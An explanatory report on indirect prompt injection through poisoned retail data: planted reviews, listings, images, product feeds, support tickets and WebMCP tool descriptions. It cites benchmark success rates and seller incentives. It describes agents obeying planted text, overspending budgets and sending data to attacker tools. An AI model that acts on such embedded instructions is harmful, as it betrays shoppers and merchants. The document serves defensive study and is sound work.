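# Poisoned business data as an attack surface for customer-facing AI agents

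## What is poisoned business data, and how can it control an AI agent?

Poisoned business data is text, images or values that someone has put into a business's ordinary records to change what an AI agent does. These records include product listings, reviews, prices, stock levels, customer records and support tickets. Sellers and customers write much of this material, and until recently only people and fairly simple software read it. Now language models read it too, and some of them can spend money. A sentence in a product review can therefore reach a system with access to someone else's payment details, and sometimes that system will act on the sentence as if that person had typed it.

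### Three kinds of customer-facing agent

A customer-facing agent is an AI system that serves customers or acts for them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents usually work: the software takes a request in ordinary language, uses a large language model (LLM) to turn it into a plan, and carries out the plan through tools such as a browser or a database query. In retail, agents differ mainly in who runs them.

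A shopper's agent works for the buyer across many shops. OpenAI launched one, called Dots, in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). In December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan and to users in Europe. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's Muse does much the same. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

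A marketplace assistant belongs to a shopping site and helps people buy from it. Amazon's is Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in the year to October 2026, by Amazon's count (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). Amazon's blocking of Muse suggests that it would rather shoppers used its own assistant than an outsider's. Alexa also does work that once went to a help desk, such as refund tracking and handling subscriptions and delivery instructions (Sood, 2026, *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*).

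A merchant's service agent answers customers on behalf of a single business. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a typical one, a chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Such an agent may read few reviews, but it reads many forms and tickets. Many retailers now run their own agents. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) cites a vendor's figure that brands with AI shopper agents grew sales 69% faster than traditional retailers over Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Brands that adopt such agents early may have been growing faster anyway, so the figure is better evidence that retailers use these agents than that the agents increase sales.

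AI agents still place a very small share of all orders. On Black Friday 2026 they placed about one in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Their orders are growing rapidly from that small base. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, put agent orders during Cyber Week at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Lack of trust is one factor limiting their use. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

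People are much more willing to take an AI agent's advice than to let it spend their money. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, which Dynamic Business covered in *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*, 78% trusted the recommendations they got from AI. So for now, planted content probably has more influence through what agents recommend than through what they buy, and a typical victim makes the purchase themselves.

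### A kettle and a review

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find a quiet kettle for under $50. The agent searches a marketplace, opens four listings and reads the reviews under each. Most reviewers comment on ordinary things, such as how fast the kettle boils or whether the lid sticks. One reviewer, however, has written an instruction for any AI agent that reads the page, directing it to recommend that kettle over the others. A person scrolling past would find this odd and move on, but the agent may well recommend the kettle.

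This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions placed in material the agent reads, rather than in the user's request, change its behaviour. The instructions can be concealed, for example as white text on a white background, but they do not have to be. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces StakeBench, a set of attack tests for agents in an online shop, points out that a plainly written instruction in a review or a page comment can be enough to hijack a shopping agent.

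The shopper in the kettle example has done nothing wrong and sees nothing unusual. In direct prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the attacker and types to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a dealer's chatbot for a quote on a new car and tries to talk it into a large discount. A merchant's service agent faces both kinds of injection, since a customer can type into the chat window or leave text in a form for the agent to read later.

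### One sequence of tokens

The review has a chance of working because of the form in which the model receives it. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it does one thing with them: it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The software around the model assembles that sequence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists the usual ingredients, and for the kettle they would arrive in roughly this order:

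1. The developer's instructions, or system message. A shopping agent's might require it to compare products fairly, stay within the budget and ask before paying.
2. Descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as search, open a page, add to basket.
3. The shopper's request for a quiet kettle under $50.
4. The model's own first output, a call to the search tool, and then the search results, which the software appends to the same sequence.
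5. The text of each listing as the agent opens it, reviews included. The planted review comes in here, somewhere between the sticking lid and the hot handle.

The model then predicts what comes next. This may be another tool call, which repeats the loop, or the answer to the shopper.

Wang and colleagues write the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t)$, where the history $h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}$ contains the user's task $x$, the agent's earlier actions, and everything it has observed so far. The function $\mathcal{A}$ takes only this history, with no separate input for trusted text. The shopper's budget in $x$ and the stranger's review in one of the $o$'s therefore affect the next action by the same route.

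Developers use role tags to separate the system message, the user's turns and the output of tools, and they train current models to give tool output the least authority. OpenAI researchers proposed this kind of training in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". But the tags are just more tokens, and nothing outside the model's training enforces them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well that learning has gone. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and estimates which role the model assigns to each token. The training passages were identical across roles except for the tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they took a short conversation about gardening and put all of it inside the tags for user text. Although everything was tagged as the user's, the passages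 that sounded like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with a probability of 2%. When the researchers removed the tags, the first figure fell only to 83%.

That detailed analysis comes from one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the same pattern appeared in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most. So the models do represent who is speaking, but they infer it largely from how the text sounds, which the writer of a review controls.

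Older software had a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, which programmers solved. An attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name, so the database can only treat whatever is entered there as a name. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this history is falsely reassuring. An LLM has no such slot because it makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

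His own example is similar to the kettle one. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden instructions to approve it. He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the kettle example, the agent is the deputy because it can change the shopper's basket and the reviewer can't.

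### Where the idea came from

Preamble, a security company, privately reported the basic weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection" that September. At the time, most people pictured a mischievous user typing at a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of the indirect version, in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. It argued that once an application fetches outside text, data and instructions become hard to tell apart, and an attacker can steer the application without interacting with it directly.

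They showed this on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, where web page text hidden from the user changed the assistant's behaviour. Their list of likely harms already included chatbots that hide particular sources or pass on undisclosed advertising, which is similar to a planted kettle review.

### Instructions, false facts and training data

Planted content can also be misleading data, which is false or slanted content that contains no instruction. For example, the kettle's seller could buy two hundred five-star ratings, or invent a "was" price so that $45 looks like half off. The difference matters for defence. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would ignore the review addressed to it, but it would still take the fake ratings into account unless it had some reason to discount them, because ratings are data it is supposed to use.

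Planted instructions can be hard to tell from honest reviews, which are also full of imperatives ("get the steel one instead", "descale it monthly"). A better test than grammar is who the writer is addressing and for what purpose. "Buy this one" is an opinion when one shopper writes it to another, but it is a planted instruction when the writer aims it at the agent, hoping the agent will follow it as an order instead of weighing it as one customer's view.

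Both of these differ from training-data poisoning, which is what machine-learning researchers usually mean by "poisoning". In training-data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. This damages the model itself, so it can affect anyone who uses the model, and deleting the original text doesn't undo it. Planted business data leaves the model unchanged and affects an agent only when the agent reads it. If the marketplace removes the review, the next shopper's agent won't see it. The exception is an agent with a long-term memory, which might copy the planted text into that memory, a risk that Greshake and colleagues foresaw. Planting business data is also far easier, because anyone who can post a review can do it. Greshake and colleagues observed that indirect injection takes less skill and money than attacks on the model and requires almost no knowledge of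 how the model works.

### Getting read, and counting successes

A large marketplace may list thousands of kettles, too many for a model to process at once, so a retrieval pipeline selects which records the model receives. A retriever finds candidates, a reranker ranks them, and a generator, the language model itself, writes the answer from the few at the top. A planted review can affect the answer only if its listing is among those few, so an attacker may also have to influence the retriever and reranker.

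Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. If they run the kettle search 100 times with the planted review in place and the agent does what the review's author wanted in 60, the rate is 60%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the goal and the setting. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, telling the agent to upload a file of secrets, most models complied in 0–2% of runs, and the weakest in 26%. In the StakeBench shop, where the attacker could write only what a reviewer or seller could write, indirect injection succeeded in roughly 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and the model behind it.

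The two experiments used different agents and mostly different models, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Another cause, a likely one, is that a demand for secret files resembles the attacks that models have learned to refuse, while a push towards a certain kettle resembles an ordinary part of shopping. The StakeBench runs used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 and older than the models that now power Dots, so the exact rates will be out of date.

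Attack success also doesn't measure whether the shopper was served. Wang and colleagues measure that separately with the task deviation rate, the share of runs in which the attack materially disrupts the job the user asked for. An attack can succeed without disrupting that job. For example, an agent can follow the planted review and still deliver a decent kettle for under $50. The shopper then has no reason to complain, but the seller of the better kettle loses the sale.

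## Who can write to the data that agents read?

The kettle attack needed only an account that can post reviews. Much of the other data an agent reads also comes from people outside the company that runs the agent. The authors differ from field to field, and so do the checks they face. On a large marketplace and the AI services connected to it, the arrangement is roughly this:

| Data | Who writes it | Who checks it first | How fast it can change | Which agents read it |
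|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title, description, attributes | The seller, or several sellers of the same product | The marketplace, against its listing rules | Whenever a seller edits | Shopper's agents, marketplace assistants |
| Reviews and ratings | Buyers, and anyone who can pose as one | The marketplace | As soon as a review passes screening | Shopper's agents, marketplace assistants |
| Customer questions and answers | Shoppers, sellers, manufacturers | The marketplace or search company | Whenever someone posts or the seller sends new data | Shopper's agents, marketplace assistants |
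| Images | The seller or brand owner | The marketplace, against its image rules | Whenever a seller uploads | Agents that process pictures or screenshots |
| Prices and stock levels | The seller, a supplier or integration software | Some platforms, against the shop's own page | Daily or faster | All three kinds |
| Product feeds | The merchant or an intermediary | The AI company, mainly for identity and format | At least daily | Shopper's agents |
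| Forms and support tickets | Anyone | Usually nobody | At once | Merchant's service agents |
| Tool descriptions | The shop's developers, and any script on the page | Usually nobody | During a visit | Shopper's agents that browse |

### Listings and images

Sellers write product titles, descriptions and attributes such as colour or capacity. Amazon's *Product detail page rules* forbid HTML, JavaScript, other code, advertising and reviews in these fields. Sellers who describe goods deceptively to get round Amazon's restrictions can lose the right to sell. The ban on code makes text harder to hide, because white text on a white background requires formatting. But a filter for code won't catch an instruction planted in plain English.

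Product pictures can also carry false data to agents, because many agents work from screenshots. In a small test with three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the picture of the 15-pack and changed nothing else. Agents then picked that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, they picked it 23% of the time. Google's *Product data specification* bans promotional text in a product's main image, so a marketplace with a similar rule has grounds to remove such a picture if it finds the text.

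### Reviews, ratings and questions

Amazon's *Community Guidelines* require customers to have spent $50 on the US site in the past 12 months before they can post a review or star rating, or answer another customer's question. This is a weak barrier to someone posing as a buyer, because they receive goods for the $50. Screening is the stronger check. Amazon reports that it uses machine learning and human investigators to analyse every review before posting it, and that it stops hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews, manipulated ratings, fake customer accounts and other abuses.

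The screening Amazon describes largely tests whether a review is authentic. A real buyer who adds a line addressed to AI agents could pass that test, so a marketplace needs to look for such text as well.

The same person writes a review and chooses its star rating, so an attacker can make the two match. This limits how far an agent can use one to check the other. Wang and colleagues tested a malicious review that pushed agents to cancel an order. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 56% of runs when the rating matched the review's negative tone and in 19% when the rating contradicted it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rating made no difference.

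A merchant may have written both the questions and the answers in a product's data, though a shopper might assume that a customer asked and someone else answered. Google has a field for these pairs, meant mainly for conversational services such as AI Mode in its search engine. According to Google's *Question and answer*, a merchant can submit up to 30 pairs per product, with a combined limit of 10,000 characters, and users, the merchant or the manufacturer may write them.

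### Prices, stock and product feeds

Most larger merchants use software that copies stock levels from a warehouse or supplier system, and often updates prices too. The merchant may then send the whole catalogue to an AI company as a product feed, a structured file with one row per item.

OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires fields including a title, a description, a main image, a price and a stock status. It suggests up to 150 characters for the title and 5,000 for the description, which is ample room for planted content. The feed doesn't include raw reviews or lists of customer questions, so reviewers can't use those to plant instructions in it. But the merchant can supply the number of reviews and the average star rating, which a marketplace would calculate from what many buyers entered. The schema's rules for the rating cover format and scope, but include no step for comparing it with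 the reviews.

OpenAI requires merchants to verify their identity before they upload products, according to its *Submit product feeds*, and its *Get Started* warns that the company may remove products or ban sellers for deceptive practices. This makes it riskier for a merchant to lie under its own name, but gives less protection against someone who has taken over a verified merchant's account.

Google requires the price in a merchant's data to match the price on the product's web page and at checkout, and it may disapprove a product whose data conflicts with the website. This catches stale prices and crude bait-and-switch offers, but it can't catch a false claim that appears in both the data and the web page, since the seller controls both.

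Merchants can update product data quickly, but removing a listing can be slow. Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce* noted in October 2025 that OpenAI was accepting updates every 15 minutes. OpenAI's *Overview* now recommends sending a full copy of the catalogue at least daily. If a product is missing from the new copy, OpenAI keeps the old record for up to 14 days, in case part of the upload was late. A marketplace that discovers a poisoned listing and only drops it from the feed could leave it in OpenAI's data for up to two weeks. To withdraw it sooner, the marketplace has to resend the record marked as ineligible for search.

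The merchant's live site should catch a false price or stock level in the feed before payment, because it checks the current offer when the customer acts. The false data can still affect which products the shopper sees. Besides the feed, ChatGPT can use public web sources or visit the shop's site on the customer's behalf, where it may find the reviews that the feed left out.

### Forms, tickets and the company's own database

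Anyone can fill in a contact form or open a support ticket, and merchants have good reason to keep this easy. The text usually reaches the service agent without anyone approving it first, because merchants use the agent to answer customers quickly.

Customers also write to the merchant's database in less obvious ways. Suppose someone orders a kettle and types an instruction for AI agents into the gift message box. The merchant stores the message with the order. When the customer later asks where the parcel is, the service agent looks up the order. The agent then receives the gift message as the output of an internal tool, from the merchant's own database, next to fields that the merchant's software filled in.

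A record is only as trustworthy as the least trusted person who can write any part of it. Access controls determine who can change a record, but if a shop lets customers write to a field, even a secure database will hold text that the shop didn't write. In its security notes for developers of browser agents, Google (2026) likewise says that output from an otherwise trustworthy website may contain malicious instructions in third-party data, such as user comments.

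Copying makes it harder to track who wrote a piece of text. If an agent summarises a ticket and saves the summary in the customer's file, text planted in the ticket can end up in a note that lists the company's own system as its author.

### Tool descriptions

WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer tools directly to AI agents, so that an agent doesn't have to work out which button to click. Each tool is a JavaScript function with a description in natural language, according to the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google. A shop might offer separate tools to search its catalogue, apply a coupon and check out. WebMCP is not yet a web standard, but Google is testing it in Chrome.

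The agent reads tool descriptions to decide which tool to call and when. It can reasonably treat a review as an opinion and ignore any orders in it, but a tool description is supposed to guide its actions, so malicious descriptions are harder to defend against. Even an honest description can mislead. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a shopping tool named "finalizeCart", which might show the shopper the basket or complete the purchase.

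A dishonest shop can write whatever it likes in the tool descriptions that agents read. gramli's *WebMCP Attack Lab* includes a demonstration electronics shop whose tool descriptions are written to persuade an agent to exceed the shopper's budget. Reviewing such descriptions in advance would be difficult because, according to Google's introduction to WebMCP (2026), an agent or browser has to visit a site to find out whether it offers tools. The group developing the WebMCP proposal had no draft of a formal threat model in May 2026, according to W3C's *webmachinelearning minutes* (2026).

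Google (2026) advises site owners to label any of their tools that return user-written content as untrusted, and any that change nothing as read-only. Each site writes its own labels, so an agent can rely on them only if the site is honest.

### Using someone else's access

An attacker who can't write to a field may be able to act through someone who can.

On Amazon, a seller can sometimes change the product data that agents read without breaking into anything. Amazon's *Get to Know the Product Detail Page* describes the page as a shared space, where anyone offering the product for sale can contribute and Amazon chooses what shoppers see. Five merchants selling the same kettle would share one page. In *Another Seller on Your Listing?*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, Michelle_Amazon lists finding another seller on "your" page among the topics sellers ask about most. Amazon gives some contributors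 priority. For images, News_Amazon explains in *Update to how product detail page images are selected* that the brand owner's come first, and those from Amazon or other brand-registered sellers fill gaps or replace poor ones. This makes it harder for an unknown seller to plant content, but planted content on a shared page may still come from someone other than the merchant who gets the order.

An attacker who hijacks a seller account gains the seller's permissions. The account's verified identity and years of honest trading also make the attacker's text look safer than it is. The attacker can edit many listings at once, and the marketplace may punish the account's owner for the edits.

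Suppliers and software companies can have even wider access. A manufacturer's product description may pass unchanged into hundreds of shops. Adyen's *product feed integration* describes how the payments company converts a merchant's catalogue to the formats that AI platforms use and sends it to platforms such as OpenAI and Meta. Stripe's *SFTP catalog ingestion* describes a similar channel, with full daily copies and optional frequent updates. These services save merchants work, but someone with one stolen login could change what several companies' agents read.

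Insiders can bypass the checks. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors, who allegedly reinstated suspended products and helped attack rival sellers' listings. The case did not involve AI agents, but the same access would let an insider approve planted content or restore it after removal.

Scripts that shops load from other companies, for advertising, analytics or chat, can also change what an agent reads. In 2018 attackers altered a chatbot supplier's script that Ticketmaster had placed on its payment page, and collected customers' card details. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a script could do to agents using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including an online checkout. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and sent it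 data from the task.

When the script replaced a genuine tool with a fake of the same name, the attack succeeded in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the method. A more careful model wouldn't help much, because the agent sees only the fake. But the user might notice, since the agent finished the original task in fewer than one run in five. When the script instead added an extra tool with a misleading description, the attack succeeded in only 36% to 61% of runs, but the agents completed 81% to 85% of their original tasks. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may therefore prefer to add a tool, despite the lower success rate.

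Lee and colleagues also tested parts of a tool's definition separately. Marking the malicious tool as read-only, without a misleading description, got it called in 87% of runs, compared with none for a neutral version. The size of that effect is uncertain, because a misleading description alone scored 93% in this test but 59% in the main experiment. Still, the result suggests that agents give significant weight to a safety label that the attacker can write.

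### Why the attacker's access matters

Attack success rates are hard to compare without a threat model, which describes what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. In StakeBench, Wang and colleagues let the attacker write reviews, ratings and seller-provided details, but not alter the page layout, create pop-ups, or tamper with the agent's instructions or the shop's servers. With this access, which is roughly what an ordinary seller or reviewer has, attacks achieved the success rates of 42% to 69% described earlier.

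For comparison, Wang and colleagues also placed attacks directly in the agent's input, where sellers and reviewers cannot write. These attacks succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, and even the lowest rate was above the highest rate for attacks that needed only seller or reviewer access. The two sets of attacks used different templates, so access may not explain the whole gap.

The tool-replacement attacks were even more successful, against models that were mostly newer than StakeBench's. This doesn't show that newer models are easier to fool, because Lee and colleagues' attacker could run code on the page, which is far more than a reviewer can do. StakeBench is more relevant to a marketplace concerned about malicious reviewers, and the tool tests are more relevant to a shop worried about its advertising scripts.

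A planted review has more opportunity to change what an agent buys when the user gives the agent discretion than when the user requests one exact product. Some StakeBench tasks gave the agent such discretion, for example to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. Wang and colleagues argue that people would plausibly delegate shopping this way.

Tests can also overstate an attacker's chances by assuming that the planted text always reaches the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who edit a single product listing. Earlier work had reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks, but it placed the edited listing straight into the model's input. When edited listings near the bottom of the shortlist had to compete for a place in the search results, about a fifth dropped out before reaching the language model. Attacks built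 with full knowledge of the model's internal workings did worst, succeeding less than 2% of the time across the whole pipeline.

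## What do sellers gain from it, and what deters them?

Sellers have a reason to poison an agent's data because the agent's answer includes very few products. A results page for "quiet kettle" might show 40 products, and a shopper can scroll through all of them. The test system that Yin and colleagues built passed five products to the language model and told it to recommend three. An agent that buys on someone's behalf may pick only one. A kettle in fourth place on a results page loses some sales to the three above it, but one that the agent leaves out may lose the sale altogether, because the shopper may never learn that it exists.

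Agents may also keep choosing the same few products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models by showing them a page of eight products and asking them to choose for a typical person. In some categories the models mostly chose a few products, and they never picked certain brands of stapler. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Part of the problem for sellers is that newer models will favour other products. If a popular model passes over a product, the seller loses that model's users all at once, and the next update may reverse the result.

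Even a place on the shortlist doesn't guarantee a sale. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that honestly recommends the best two products for each shopper. The shopper then gives too much weight to whichever of price or quality stands out. A good kettle can lose to a worse one because the comparison makes its price look high. So a seller has reason to influence which rival appears beside its product, as well as its own position.

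### How much assistants sell

Most of the evidence on sales comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Amazon credited its earlier assistant, Rufus, with nearly $12 billion in extra annualised sales in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping assistant drove $12 billion in sales for 2025*. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't.

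Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which covers a wider range of shops, reports that visitors who clicked through from an AI service were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. Neither Adobe's comparison nor Jassy's isolates the effect of the AI, because someone who clicks a chatbot's link may have already decided to buy, and people who shop a lot may be quicker to try an assistant.

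EMARKETER expected AI platforms to account for only 1.5% of online retail sales in 2026, or $20.9 billion. But a seller profits from a recommendation even when shoppers place the order themselves.

### Promotion, sabotage, fraud and theft

The most obvious motive is to promote one's own product, which matters most to unknown brands. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports that after the researchers planted instructions on a web page for an invented camera, Bing's assistant recommended it about as often as real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

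A seller may also want to harm a rival. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to push a competitor down in ordinary search, apart from removing links to its site. But a language model reads all its sources together, so a claim on one page that another company's product is unsafe can affect how the model treats that product. The claim can also be on a third site. In their tests on Bing, attacks from third sites worked less often than direct ones, but in 80% of the successful cases the assistant didn't mention the page that contained the attack, so the seller who benefits can plausibly deny involvement.

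Sabotage can also mean causing sales the merchant doesn't want. Kamel and Sumner warn in *Examining the hidden prompt problem* that attackers could steer agents towards goods with thin margins or high return rates, leaving the merchant with the cost.

An ordinary seller wants repeat customers and decent ratings, but a fraudster who ships counterfeits, or nothing at all, needs only enough orders through the agent to make a profit before the marketplace closes the account. A dishonest customer can also try to get a refund from a merchant's service agent by planting text in a ticket. Data thieves want names, addresses or order histories and may have no product to sell, so the threat of losing a place in the rankings is unlikely to deter them.

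### Fake reviews and search spam

Sellers already pay to distort the data that shoppers read. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. Sellers typically refunded the price of the product once a five-star review appeared, and for roughly 15% of the products they also paid a commission, averaging about $6. The fake reviews raised sales. After sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

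A seller that refunds buyers for 50 fake reviews of a $45 kettle would pay out $2,250, although its real cost is lower because it also made 50 sales. A planted instruction could be much cheaper, because it might need only one review or an edit to the seller's own listing, if it reaches the model and the model follows it.

Some evidence suggests that businesses also post fake negative reviews of their rivals. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied Yelp reviews of Boston-area restaurants, about 16% of which Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews, as one would expect if rivals were writing them.

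Platforms can penalize sellers who manipulate them, as Google has done with search spam. In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that thousands of paid links had lifted the American retailer J.C. Penney to the top of Google's results for everyday goods. Google demoted the company, and within two hours it fell from first to 71st place for one type of luggage. The penalty lasted about three months. Kamel and Sumner argue that punishments like this discouraged companies from trying again, and they want similar penalties for manipulating AI agents.

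That is probably right for companies with a reputation to protect, but search spam never went away. Google's current policy describes more than a dozen kinds, including white text on a white background. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) dates that trick back a quarter of a century. The same trick has now turned up in a US court filing.

### Two sellers and a ban

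Nestaas and colleagues argue that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all of them end up worse off when everyone does. Suppose two sellers offer equally good kettles, and an agent's recommendations produce 100 sales a week, each worth $10 in profit. Two honest sellers split the sales equally. If only one attacks, it gets 80 sales and spends $50 a week on the attack. If both attack, the recommendations get worse, some shoppers give up on the agent, and the sellers split just 60 sales. These numbers are illustrative, as are the weekly profits that follow from them:

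| | B is honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A $500, B $500 | A $200, B $750 |
| **A attacks** | A $750, B $200 | A $250, B $250 |

Seller A earns more by attacking, whether or not B attacks. Attacking earns A $750 rather than $500 if B is honest, and $250 rather than $200 if B attacks. B faces the same choice, so both attack, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had stayed honest.

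Nestaas and colleagues asked two AI search services to choose among four competing products. They found that the owner of an honest page could get more recommendations by adding an attack, no matter how many of the other pages already contained one. But as more pages contained attacks, every product did worse than when all the pages were honest. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

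The experiment counted recommendations, but sellers care about sales, and a shopper whose assistant refuses to help still needs a kettle. If total sales in the example stayed at 100 when both sellers attacked, each would earn $450, losing only the cost of its attack. Shoppers would bear most of the harm because they would get worse advice.

Not every seller loses when everyone attacks. The example assumes that the kettles are equally good. A seller whose kettle is so bad that no agent with accurate data would recommend it would earn nothing without the attacks and may earn something from them, so it has no reason to want them to stop.

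Now suppose the marketplace bans any seller it catches. Attacking an honest rival for one week gains a seller $250. If the marketplace catches attackers with probability $q$ each week, and a caught seller loses $L$ in future profit, the attack doesn't pay when $qL > 250$. Assume that the seller keeps the takings from the week in which it is caught. The chance of detection needed to deter it then depends heavily on how easily it can come back:

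| After a ban, the seller | Loss ($L$) | Weekly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out for 50 weeks | $25,000 | More than 1% |
| Returns under a new name for $1,000 | $1,000 | More than 25% |
| Returns under a new name for $100 | $100 | No chance is high enough |

Even weak detection is enough to deter sellers if a ban lasts. But if a banned seller can return under a new name for $100, the ban is just a small business expense, and even perfect detection won't deter them. Search spammers have even found a way to get a good reputation with the new name, by buying expired web addresses to exploit the former owners' standing, which Google's policy prohibits.

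A marketplace can make a new name worth less, for example by holding back a new seller's first payments or keeping its products off agents' shortlists for a while. But these measures also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this disadvantage is hard to avoid wherever people can easily change their names.

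Bans also make a new form of sabotage possible. Nestaas and colleagues note that someone could use forbidden search tricks to boost a competitor, in the hope that the search engine penalizes the competitor for them. Similarly, an attacker could post a review that praises a rival's kettle and contains an easily detected instruction. A marketplace that bans the beneficiary of every planted review would then ban the rival.

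Sellers might restrain each other without any ban if they expect to compete for years. Suppose each of the two kettle sellers would respond to an attack by attacking every week from then on. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Staying honest pays if

$$\frac{500}{1-\delta} \geq 750 + \frac{250\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \geq 0.5$. Almost any real business values next week's dollar at far more than 50 cents, so restraint looks easy.

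Deterrence through retaliation depends on each seller noticing the other's attack. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) makes the same assumption in its analysis of repeated games of this kind, but acknowledges that real sellers see only indirect signs, such as changes in rankings or traffic. A large marketplace also has thousands of kettle listings and a constant supply of new sellers, and the threat of retaliation is unlikely to deter a seller who plans to leave next month.

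More surprisingly, Hu finds that a partial defence can make attacks more attractive. When attacks nearly always work, simultaneous attacks often spoil the recommendations for everyone, and attackers may also have to spend more to succeed that often. Cutting the success rate to a middling level can reduce these losses and expenses by more than it reduces the gains. This happens only under some conditions, but a lower success rate therefore doesn't guarantee fewer attacks.

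### Laws on reviews and sellers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule on consumer reviews since October 2024. It bans fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The FTC first enforced the rule publicly in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies.

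Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation and notes that the letters were not findings of liability. One such penalty would wipe out two years of honest profit in the kettle example, but a seller may never have to pay it, especially if they are abroad.

EU law has banned fake reviews since May 2022, and any business that displays reviews must say whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act added a similar ban in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. In June 2025, Amazon gave the authority formal undertakings to strengthen its systems against fake reviews and against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different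 item.

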